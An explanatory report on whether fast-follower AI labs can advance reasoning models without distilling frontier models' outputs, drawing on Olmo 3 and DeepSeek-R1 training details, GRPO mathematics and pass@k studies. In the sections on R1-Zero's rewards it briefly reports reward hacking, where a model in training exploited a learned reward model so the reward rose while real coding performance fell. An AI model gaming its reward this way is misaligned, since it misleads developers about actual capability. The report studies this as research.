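# Can fast-follower AI labs advance reasoning without frontier models' outputs?

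## What would it mean to do without a leader's outputs?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. This written reasoning, which can run to thousands of words, is called its reasoning trace. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. Since then a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have built most of the frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. Fast followers are labs that reach the same level within months to about a year. The best known are the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team.

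Chinese labs stay close to the leading labs with far fewer chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes a substantial lead in computing power for the democracies, but Chinese labs that are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. The leading labs usually attribute this to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case a rival's stronger model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

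Whether that explanation holds now matters for policy, because the leaders are talking about slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition by late July for an international framework to throttle AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for slower gains without a halt to training. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) instead argued for a pause as soon as possible.

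*America First*, a Substack essay, argues that two common beliefs are hard to reconcile: that China would overtake the United States if American labs slowed down, and that Chinese models improve by copying public American ones. If followers depend on the leader's outputs, a pause by the leader would stall them too, even without a treaty; otherwise, the leader would lose its lead by pausing. The essay calls the first possibility speculation and asks what proportion of a non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models, which nobody knows. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) are likewise less concerned with today's lag than with what the gap would become if American labs slowed.

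### How a lab makes a reasoning model

Most labs keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published all the training data for its Olmo 3 models. The models are therefore a good worked example, though they are well short of the frontier. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages in order.

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the time. The model trains on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Mid-training continues the same task on a much smaller set of better text, heavy in mathematics, code and questions with answers. The Olmo team then added a stage of training on long documents, because a model that reasons at length has to keep track of its own earlier steps. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has not yet learned to follow instructions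 or to reason before answering.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce full reasoning traces and answers to example problems. Some labs use only a small set of traces, just enough to prepare the model for the last stage, and call this a cold start. The Olmo team also added a round of preference tuning, which most builders of reasoning models had skipped. This trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt, shifting it towards the better ones.

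In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying examples. It tries each problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Olmo 3 uses a variant of GRPO, a DeepSeek method that scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the Olmo team removed problems that the model already solved too often, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) records.

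Producing the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days, and the later stages took about nine. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the model scored 66.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 70.7% after preference tuning and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. Running the reinforcement learning about three times as long raised the score to 78.1%. The model had therefore reached most of its final score through imitation, before reinforcement learning began. These figures don't show how far reinforcement learning alone would have taken the same base model.

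### Where another lab's outputs can enter

In its original, technical sense, "distillation" means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. An outside customer can't do this with a commercial model, because the developer doesn't expose those probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 authors, explains that the word now also covers training on text collected from a stronger model. Developers can withhold some of that text too. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning traces from users by default, and Google began hiding Gemini's, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. Developers also use their own large models to train small ones, which is called self-distillation and doesn't depend on another developer.

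The amounts in the table come from Ettinger and colleagues and from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). This report adds the ways another developer's outputs can get in.

| Stage | What the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think trained on | Possible outside outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | about 6 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text | chatbot text that people have posted online |
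| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens of selected text | reasoning traces; older data that a stronger model has rewritten |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.3 million examples | traces and answers to copy |
| Preference tuning | about 200,000 pairs of answers | either answer, or the judgement between them |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 problems | problems, test cases and grades, but not the attempts |

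The first of these can happen without a lab intending it. The Olmo team's crawler gathered scientific and educational pages between September 2024 and June 2025. Chatbots had by then been in wide use for about two years, so any crawl from those months will have collected some of their output.

Mid-training is easier to overlook. Olmo 3's mid-training data included reasoning traces for mathematics and programming tasks written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In small trial runs, one set of these traces added about 14 points on a mathematics test. In a full-sized run, all the traces and instruction data together raised the average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. The Olmo team also released versions called RL-Zero, which skip the copying stages and go directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. These versions still aren't independent of other labs' reasoning, because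 their base model was trained on OpenAI's traces. Determining whether a model learned to reason by itself therefore requires knowing what was in its mid-training data, which most labs don't publish.

The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its model on outputs from two Chinese models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. It had to filter out examples that mentioned other developers, and reasoning traces that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. An American lab was therefore distilling from fast followers, and it indirectly inherited whatever they had taken from others.

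Copying another model's outputs also stopped helping the Olmo team. When they fine-tuned their model further on traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong model of the same size, its results got worse. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that they were "approaching saturation on learning from imitation". The same traces still helped somewhat when the team paired each with a deliberately poor answer and trained the model on the contrast.

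In reinforcement learning the attempts have to be on-policy, meaning that the model in training must have just generated them itself. Another lab's model therefore can't supply them, and Lambert points out in Interconnects that generating them takes most of the compute. Another lab's model can still act as a judge. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, among other uses, had Claude grade answers against a rubric and used the scores as the reward. A program can usually grade mathematics and code, but there may be no program that can grade an essay or a piece of advice, so a strong judge is more useful there. A grade carries much less information than a worked solution, though, so a follower that uses a leader's model only as a judge gets less of its reasoning.

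Lambert thinks most distillation is duller than any of this: labs use a model to clean and refine data they already have.

### Independent of what?

People who say that a follower did it alone can mean three quite different things.

The narrowest claim is that no outside model's reasoning traces went into training. This claim bears most directly on the leaders' accusation, and labs have tried to satisfy it. DeepSeek made the most famous attempt with R1-Zero, applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model without any example traces.

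A stricter claim is that a lab used no AI-generated text in training at all. Hardly any lab that trains on current web data could honestly claim this. However, this kind of dependence matters little for a pause, because a follower keeps the text it has already downloaded whatever the leader does next. A pause can cut off only the supply of new text from stronger models.

The strictest meaning is that the follower took no ideas from the leader. Followers clearly fail this test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that several labs had reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. It compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners put in the effort to match once they knew it was possible. Copying of this sort needs no access to a model, so blocking accounts doesn't prevent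 it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and from limited public information. Followers would have fewer discoveries to copy if the leader stopped making them or kept them secret. Leaders also take ideas from followers, whose publications they read.

### Matching and going beyond

A follower can match what a leader has already shown to be possible, or it can do something that no model has done. Epoch AI separates three routes for labs with little compute: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, and using the leaders' models. Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking the leaders, while the other two mainly help them catch up. However, a model distilled from another can sometimes surpass it. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Claude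 Opus, in large part because it had been distilled well from Opus. He thinks it unlikely that a Chinese lab would pass the American frontier this way, but he doesn't rule it out.

Whether a follower depends on a leader's outputs changes what a pause would do. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below full speed while the companies keep deploying their models. Followers could then still query the best public model. A lab that could only copy would keep catching up to a model that had stopped improving, and would stall only near that model's level. The leader would lose much of its lead in either case, but only a follower that could advance independently could go on to pass it.

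A leader that withholds its new models from outside users can keep improving in private, while a lab that only copies is left with the outputs it has already collected and the older models it can still access. The claim that followers would stall is therefore much stronger for withholding than for a pause, but people often use evidence about one to argue about the other.

### What else followers get from the leader's country

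tilmanr and Schaeffer list model outputs as one of several things Chinese labs get from the United States, along with smuggled chips, training environments, espionage, returning staff, and help from American models in the research itself. A training environment is a set of tasks packaged with the software and automatic checks that reinforcement learning needs, and a lab can buy one from a specialist firm. Help with research is easy to confuse with distillation because both use a frontier model's outputs. But when an engineer in Beijing has Claude write a data pipeline, the output is used as working code and never becomes a training example. Losing access to frontier models would slow such a lab down even if it had never distilled anything.

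Chips are the hardest to separate from outputs, because each can partly substitute for the other. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese labs can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and Lambert describes paying for a rival's outputs as another way to get compute, since someone else's processors generate the data. A lab that could no longer buy those outputs could generate data by running an open model on its own machines, but this takes a lot of compute. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate data on the Frontier supercomputer. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, on 1,024 newer and faster chips over about 56 days. The comparison is rough, because the chips differ and the data served the whole Olmo 3 family.

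### The tests

Four tests recur in the evidence.

- **AIME** is an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it.
- **GPQA** asks multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists at graduate level.
- **LiveCodeBench** takes recent problems from programming contests and runs each solution against hidden test cases.
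- **SWE-Bench** hands the model a real bug report from an open-source project and checks whether its repair passes the project's tests.

Benchmark scores vary from run to run. Ettinger and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.5 points on AIME, where they averaged 32 attempts per problem, and about 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench, where they averaged ten. On GPQA, with one attempt per question, it was about 1.5 points, so a gap of a point or two on that benchmark is very little evidence that one model is better than another.

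## Can a model learn to reason from rewards alone?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without any fine-tuning on example traces. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Guo and colleagues left out human examples partly to save effort, but also because they suspected that a model searching freely would find ways of reasoning that the examples would have kept it from finding. People who write out solutions tend to omit their checks and false starts, so a model trained to reproduce those solutions may never learn to check itself.

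### Problems and rewards

A base model only continues text, so the team first had to get it to attempt problems. They put each problem into a short prompt about an assistant who thinks a question through and then answers it, with separate tags around the thinking and the answer. The prompt gave no advice on how to think, because the team wanted to see which strategies would appear during training.

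The supplement to the version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists about 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming tasks and 15,000 logic puzzles. A program could mark all of them. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The list may be incomplete, because it totals about 80,000 problems, while the run used 32 problems at each of 10,400 steps and went through its data 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000.

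The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly. For math problems, a program compared the final answer with the reference answer, and for programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward, so a response could ramble or switch languages halfway and still receive the full reward.

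Guo and colleagues decided against using a second neural network as the judge because, over a long training run, a model tends to find answers that such a network scores too highly, a problem known as reward hacking. The team saw this later when it trained with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse. The team had also tried grading each step of the reasoning, and searching through partial solutions as DeepMind's AlphaGo searches through Go moves. It gave up on both because steps in ordinary reasoning are hard to define and even harder to grade, and a text can continue in far more ways than a board game.

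The reinforcement learning run took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, so the run added roughly 3%. The run's cost excludes earlier experiments on a smaller model, which used other chips. Guo and colleagues concluded that the method needs hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, rather than large amounts of human annotation. A fast follower can get all three without querying a frontier model.

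### How good R1-Zero was

DeepSeek also made an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model as R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, about half of R1-Zero's score. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, compared with 75.8% for R1-Zero, and 36.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 50.0%.

The December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2% on AIME, 75.7% on GPQA and 63.4% on LiveCodeBench. R1-Zero therefore roughly matched a frontier model in mathematics and science but was well behind it in programming. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem raised R1-Zero's AIME score to 86.7%. Human entrants average about 38%.

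The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, gave R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0%. The higher figure may reflect the last part of the run, after the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens at step 8,200. Both accuracy and answer length jumped after that change.

### Longer answers, self-checking and mixed languages

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not depend on length. This is probably because longer attempts at hard problems more often ended in a correct answer, so training reinforced whatever made them long.

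Self-checking also became more common. The team counted words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check" in the model's answers, and found five to seven times as many by the end. This overstates the change in how the model reasoned, because longer answers would contain more of these words anyway. The word "wait" is better evidence, since it hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. But that last increase came at about the time the team raised the length limit.

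The best-known example comes from an intermediate version of the model, working on an equation with nested square roots. After several lines of algebra, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. Nobody had rewarded it for rechecking its work. It didn't invent the phrase, because the base model had been trained on a great deal of human writing. The next section examines how much of the reasoning came from that writing.

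R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. Its traces were hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, probably because its base model had learned mainly from those two languages and the reward didn't depend on which one it used. Its final summaries gave only the answer. R1-Zero was also narrow, scoring well below DeepSeek-V3 on two other kinds of task. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.1%. On Aider, a test of editing code, they scored 12.2% and 49.6%.

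### What R1 added

DeepSeek built R1, the more polished model released alongside R1-Zero, to fix these defects. People often run the two together, but R1 did learn from example traces. Its training had four stages, all of which began from or built on DeepSeek-V3-Base:

1. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long traces, as a cold start.
2. It ran reinforcement learning much as it had for R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
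3. It had the resulting model attempt many problems, kept about 600,000 correct and readable attempts, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the whole set.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, now also rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
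|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

The extra stages made R1 much better at following instructions and programming but did little for its mathematics. R1 scored less than two points above R1-Zero on AIME, about four points below it on GPQA, and 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. On this evidence, DeepSeek's models didn't get their skill at mathematics from example traces.

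The cold start took the base model to 59.0% on AIME with only a few thousand traces, whereas R1-Zero started from 15.6% and needed thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. Once a model has learned to reason this way, training another model on its traces passes on much of the skill, so it matters where the cold-start traces came from.

By the *Nature* supplement's account, the cold start was self-distillation, because its traces came from R1-Zero. The team had R1-Zero attempt thousands of problems several times each and kept the correct, readable attempts. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 tidied the traces and translated any that had switched away from the question's language.

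The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* had been vaguer. It listed R1-Zero's outputs among several sources, including "directly prompting models" to write detailed answers with reflection and checking, but didn't name those models. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had used their models' outputs. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, *Scientific American* reported. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' replications suggested the recipe was good enough not to need such examples. DeepSeek hasn't published the training data, so the main evidence about R1 is the company's own account. R1-Zero is the stronger case, since its recipe has no stage after pre-training at which anyone could have added reasoning examples.

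DeepSeek's accounts also differ on what the cold start was for. In the first version, DeepSeek says the cold start prevented an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning. In the supplement, it calls the motivation "primarily product-driven", because users like traces that read like someone thinking aloud. R1-Zero had reached a high score without a cold start, so it can't have been essential in DeepSeek's case. Other base models may start out much weaker, which matters because of how GRPO learns.

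### How GRPO turns marks into learning

Training should make a correct answer much more likely if the model nearly always fails the problem, but change nothing if the model always solves it. The raw reward doesn't capture this difference, so training methods use the *advantage*, which is the reward minus the model's average reward on that problem.

The usual method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets this expectation from a second network, called a value model, which predicts the final reward from the answer so far. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two objections to the value model. It is usually about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train, because the reward arrives only at the last token while its predictions have to be accurate at every token. Long reasoning makes this worse, because the model may correct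 a mistake a thousand tokens later, so the final reward is hard to predict from the first half of a trace.

GRPO estimates the expectation by having the model try the same problem several times. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The group's average does the job of the value model, so there is no second network to train. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

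Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero. Training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones somewhat less likely.

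*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general rule for how GRPO weights attempts. If a share $p$ of the attempts is correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With one success in eight attempts, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With seven successes in eight, each success gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. GRPO therefore gives each attempt with the rarer outcome more weight.

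Two safeguards limit how far each update can move the model. For efficiency, DeepSeek had R1-Zero write 8,192 attempts at a time and then used them for 16 successive updates. By the last of these, the model was no longer quite the one that had written the attempts. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$ is the probability that the model now gives to token $t$ of attempt $i$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t})$ is the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. Each token then gets a score:

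$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

Training maximises the average of these scores, taken first over the tokens of each attempt, then over the attempts in the group, and finally over many problems.

The first safeguard is the clip, which PPO also uses. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, a token from a correct attempt stops being reinforced once it has become 20% more likely than before, and a token from a wrong attempt stops being penalized once it has become 20% less likely. This keeps one lucky or unlucky batch from pushing the model very far. Guo and colleagues found that a tight clip wasted much of the training signal and a loose one risked instability. They set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which is very loose, for R1's first round of reinforcement learning.

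The second safeguard, $D_{i,t}$, penalises drift away from a fixed copy of the model called the reference model. If $s$ is the probability that the reference model gives a token divided by the probability that the current model gives it, then

$$D_{i,t} = s - \log s - 1$$

This penalty is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. For example, it is about 0.31 when the reference model gives a token twice the probability that the current model does. In PPO, the penalty is usually part of the reward at every token, so it adds up over a long answer and can discourage length. GRPO keeps the penalty separate from the reward, which also keeps the advantage simple to calculate.

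The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. For R1-Zero, the team used only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could end up very far from where it started.

GRPO is not necessarily a better learner than PPO. When DeepSeek compared them on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantages are that it needs less computing power and less tuning, which suits a lab with few chips. Several labs have since modified GRPO's formula.

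### The first correct answer

If all eight attempts in the example fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model has used compute on eight attempts without learning anything about how to solve the problem. Early on, the format reward can still favor attempts that use the tags, but that stops once all of them do.

A problem is therefore useful only if the model sometimes solves it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success among $G$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^G$:

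| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 16 attempts | In 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 16 would fail about 85% of the time, leaving the model no success to learn from. At 0.1%, this would happen nearly every time. Making eight times as many attempts would help, but it would take about eight times as much compute.

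*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that rare success slows learning in a second way. Even when a group of attempts contains a success, the size of the update has an upper limit proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. The limit is highest when the model succeeds on half its attempts, and about a fifth as high when it succeeds on 1%.

R1-Zero started with an average of 15.6% on AIME. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success about 93% of the time. An average like that includes some problems that the model often solves and others that it never does. The model can start by learning from the problems it sometimes solves, and this may help it solve harder ones later. Its progress on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, fits this account. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to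 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

Mroueh analysed the same dependence mathematically. In an idealised version of GRPO, the odds of success after each round equal the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor greater than one. The model therefore improves by an amount that depends partly on its starting odds, but if those odds are zero, they stay at zero. In theory any chance above zero is enough, but the analysis assumes that the exact success rate is known during training. A real run has to find a success by sampling, and 16 attempts may not produce one.

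DeepSeek found a related limit with small base models. It first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they became repetitive but no more accurate. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters all improved substantially. A follower that wants to train on rewards alone needs its own capable base model.

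### Getting to the first success

A cold start raises $p$ before reinforcement learning begins. If a few thousand traces lift the success rate on a set of problems from 1% to 20%, the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success goes from 15% to 97%. The traces don't have to cover those particular problems if they teach habits that make success more common across problems, such as working in steps and checking the result. Reinforcement learning can then improve the model further using its own attempts. For a lab with a weak base model, a stronger model's traces would help most during the cold start.

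A lab can also find the first successes by itself, through rejection sampling. It samples many attempts at each problem, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats the process with the improved model. DeepSeek used rejection sampling to collect the 600,000 reasoning examples for R1's third stage, although by then its model often succeeded.

A weaker model with a success rate of $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average to produce one correct trace. At a success rate of 1%, collecting a correct trace for each of 5,000 problems would take about 500,000 attempts, roughly a tenth of the 5.3 million generated during R1-Zero's training. At 0.1%, it would take about 5 million, nearly as many as in that whole run. Rejection sampling is wasteful, but at these rates a lab with enough compute for reinforcement learning could still do it.

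Rejection sampling is also a weaker way to learn than reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* compared several methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on correct attempts worked clearly better when they came from the current version of the model than when they all came from the starting version, though the difference appeared only later in training. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did better than both. Fine-tuning treats all correct attempts alike and discards the wrong ones, whereas GRPO also learns from the wrong ones. Rejection sampling is therefore more useful as a first step than as a substitute for reinforcement learning.

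Luck is another problem when successes are rare. A blind guess at an AIME answer is right about once in a thousand tries. If a model solves a problem only 0.1% of the time, its correct attempts may contain no sound reasoning, and training on them would teach it bad reasoning. DeepSeek's science questions offered four to eight choices, so guessing would succeed between 12% and 25% of the time. Such questions nearly always produce some reward, but that reward is weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

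Choosing problems of the right difficulty reduces the need for traces or mass sampling. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small second model to predict which problems the main model would solve only some of the time, then trained the main model on those. On a set of more than three million mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in about half as many steps and finished at 52.6%, compared with 48.3% for ordinary GRPO. The gain held for all five models they tested, from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Any lab with a large and varied set of problems can use this method.

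All these methods require a program that can recognise a correct answer. For writing and other tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and reward models. It used the reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

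## How much of R1-Zero's reasoning was already in its base model?

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no example traces, but its base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Some of that text came from OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned from them indirectly. Even if none of it had, reinforcement learning may only make a base model produce more often what it could already produce, in which case pre-training deserves most of the credit.

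### OpenAI's answers in the pre-training data

DeepSeek concedes that V3-Base was trained on some of OpenAI's output. According to the appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*, the pre-training data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, but some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have gained knowledge. DeepSeek denies adding such text on purpose, including in the "cooldown" at the end of pre-training, which is roughly when the Olmo team added traces from OpenAI's models.

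*Scientific American* reported that DeepSeek gave *Nature*'s referees a similar answer, denying that R1 had copied OpenAI's reasoning examples but acknowledging that the base model would have absorbed any AI-generated text already on the web. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who refereed the paper, points out that the method needs a base model that already guesses right some of the time. The article adds that V3-Base may have been good at guessing partly because its web data included other models' outputs. If so, OpenAI's text could have helped R1-Zero reach its first correct answers, even though its later training included none of it.

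Outsiders can't measure how much the base model contributed to R1-Zero's reasoning. In the essay *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher complains that DeepSeek gave detailed counts of its training problems but didn't say where the data came from.

However, V3-Base could have learned little of R1-Zero's long, self-correcting reasoning from OpenAI's models. Its training data end in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, so the OpenAI answers in them came from ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o, which rarely check their work or start again. On a collection of 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens per answer and solved 24.7%, while R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. V3-Base could still have picked up facts and standard methods from GPT-4o's answers.

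Test problems could also have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it admits that this filter misses paraphrases. AIME 2024 took place in February 2024, before the training data's cutoff, so R1-Zero's score on it is somewhat doubtful. But R1-Zero did even better on the 2024 Chinese olympiad, which took place after the cutoff. R1 also solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, close to o1's 80%. Memorised answers therefore can't explain much of these models' skill.

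### A base model older than o1

DeepSeek also ran a control experiment. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. No reasoning model was publicly available at the time, so the base model can't have read one's traces. After about 10,000 updates, the trained model did much better than Alibaba's own instruction-following version:

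| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | not given |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after reinforcement learning | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The AIME 2025 result is the better evidence, because those problems weren't online yet when Alibaba trained the base model. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a model's reasoning without any traces from a reasoning model.

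The control is limited because Qwen2-Math had presumably been trained on ordinary chatbot answers too and because it finished far below R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributed the failure of a 7-billion-parameter model in its own early experiments to the model's size, but Qwen2-Math is just as small and did improve. Qwen2-Math's heavy training on mathematics is a likely reason, which would mean that the content of pre-training matters as well as model size.

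### What the base model can do with more attempts

A single attempt shows what a model usually does, which may be much less than it can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when $k = 1$, and when $k$ is large it estimates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

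A small invented example shows how the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of its attempts and another on 2%. Training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. A problem with success rate $p$ has a pass@k of $1-(1-p)^k$, so the averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
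| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the model's accuracy, but the base model overtakes it at the seventh attempt because it can still solve both problems.

Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in real models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning without example traces. The trained versions scored higher at small $k$ on all six mathematics tests, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these tests, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Even a trained model that began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 eventually fell behind. Results were similar for programming and visual problems.

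The gap also widened during training. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Results were similar across six reinforcement learning methods, including PPO and GRPO.

With many attempts, a model can also reach a correct answer by guessing. A model that guessed blindly at an AIME answer 256 times would hit the right number about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of the six problems they could judge. The programming results are also unlikely to be luck, since a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by accident.

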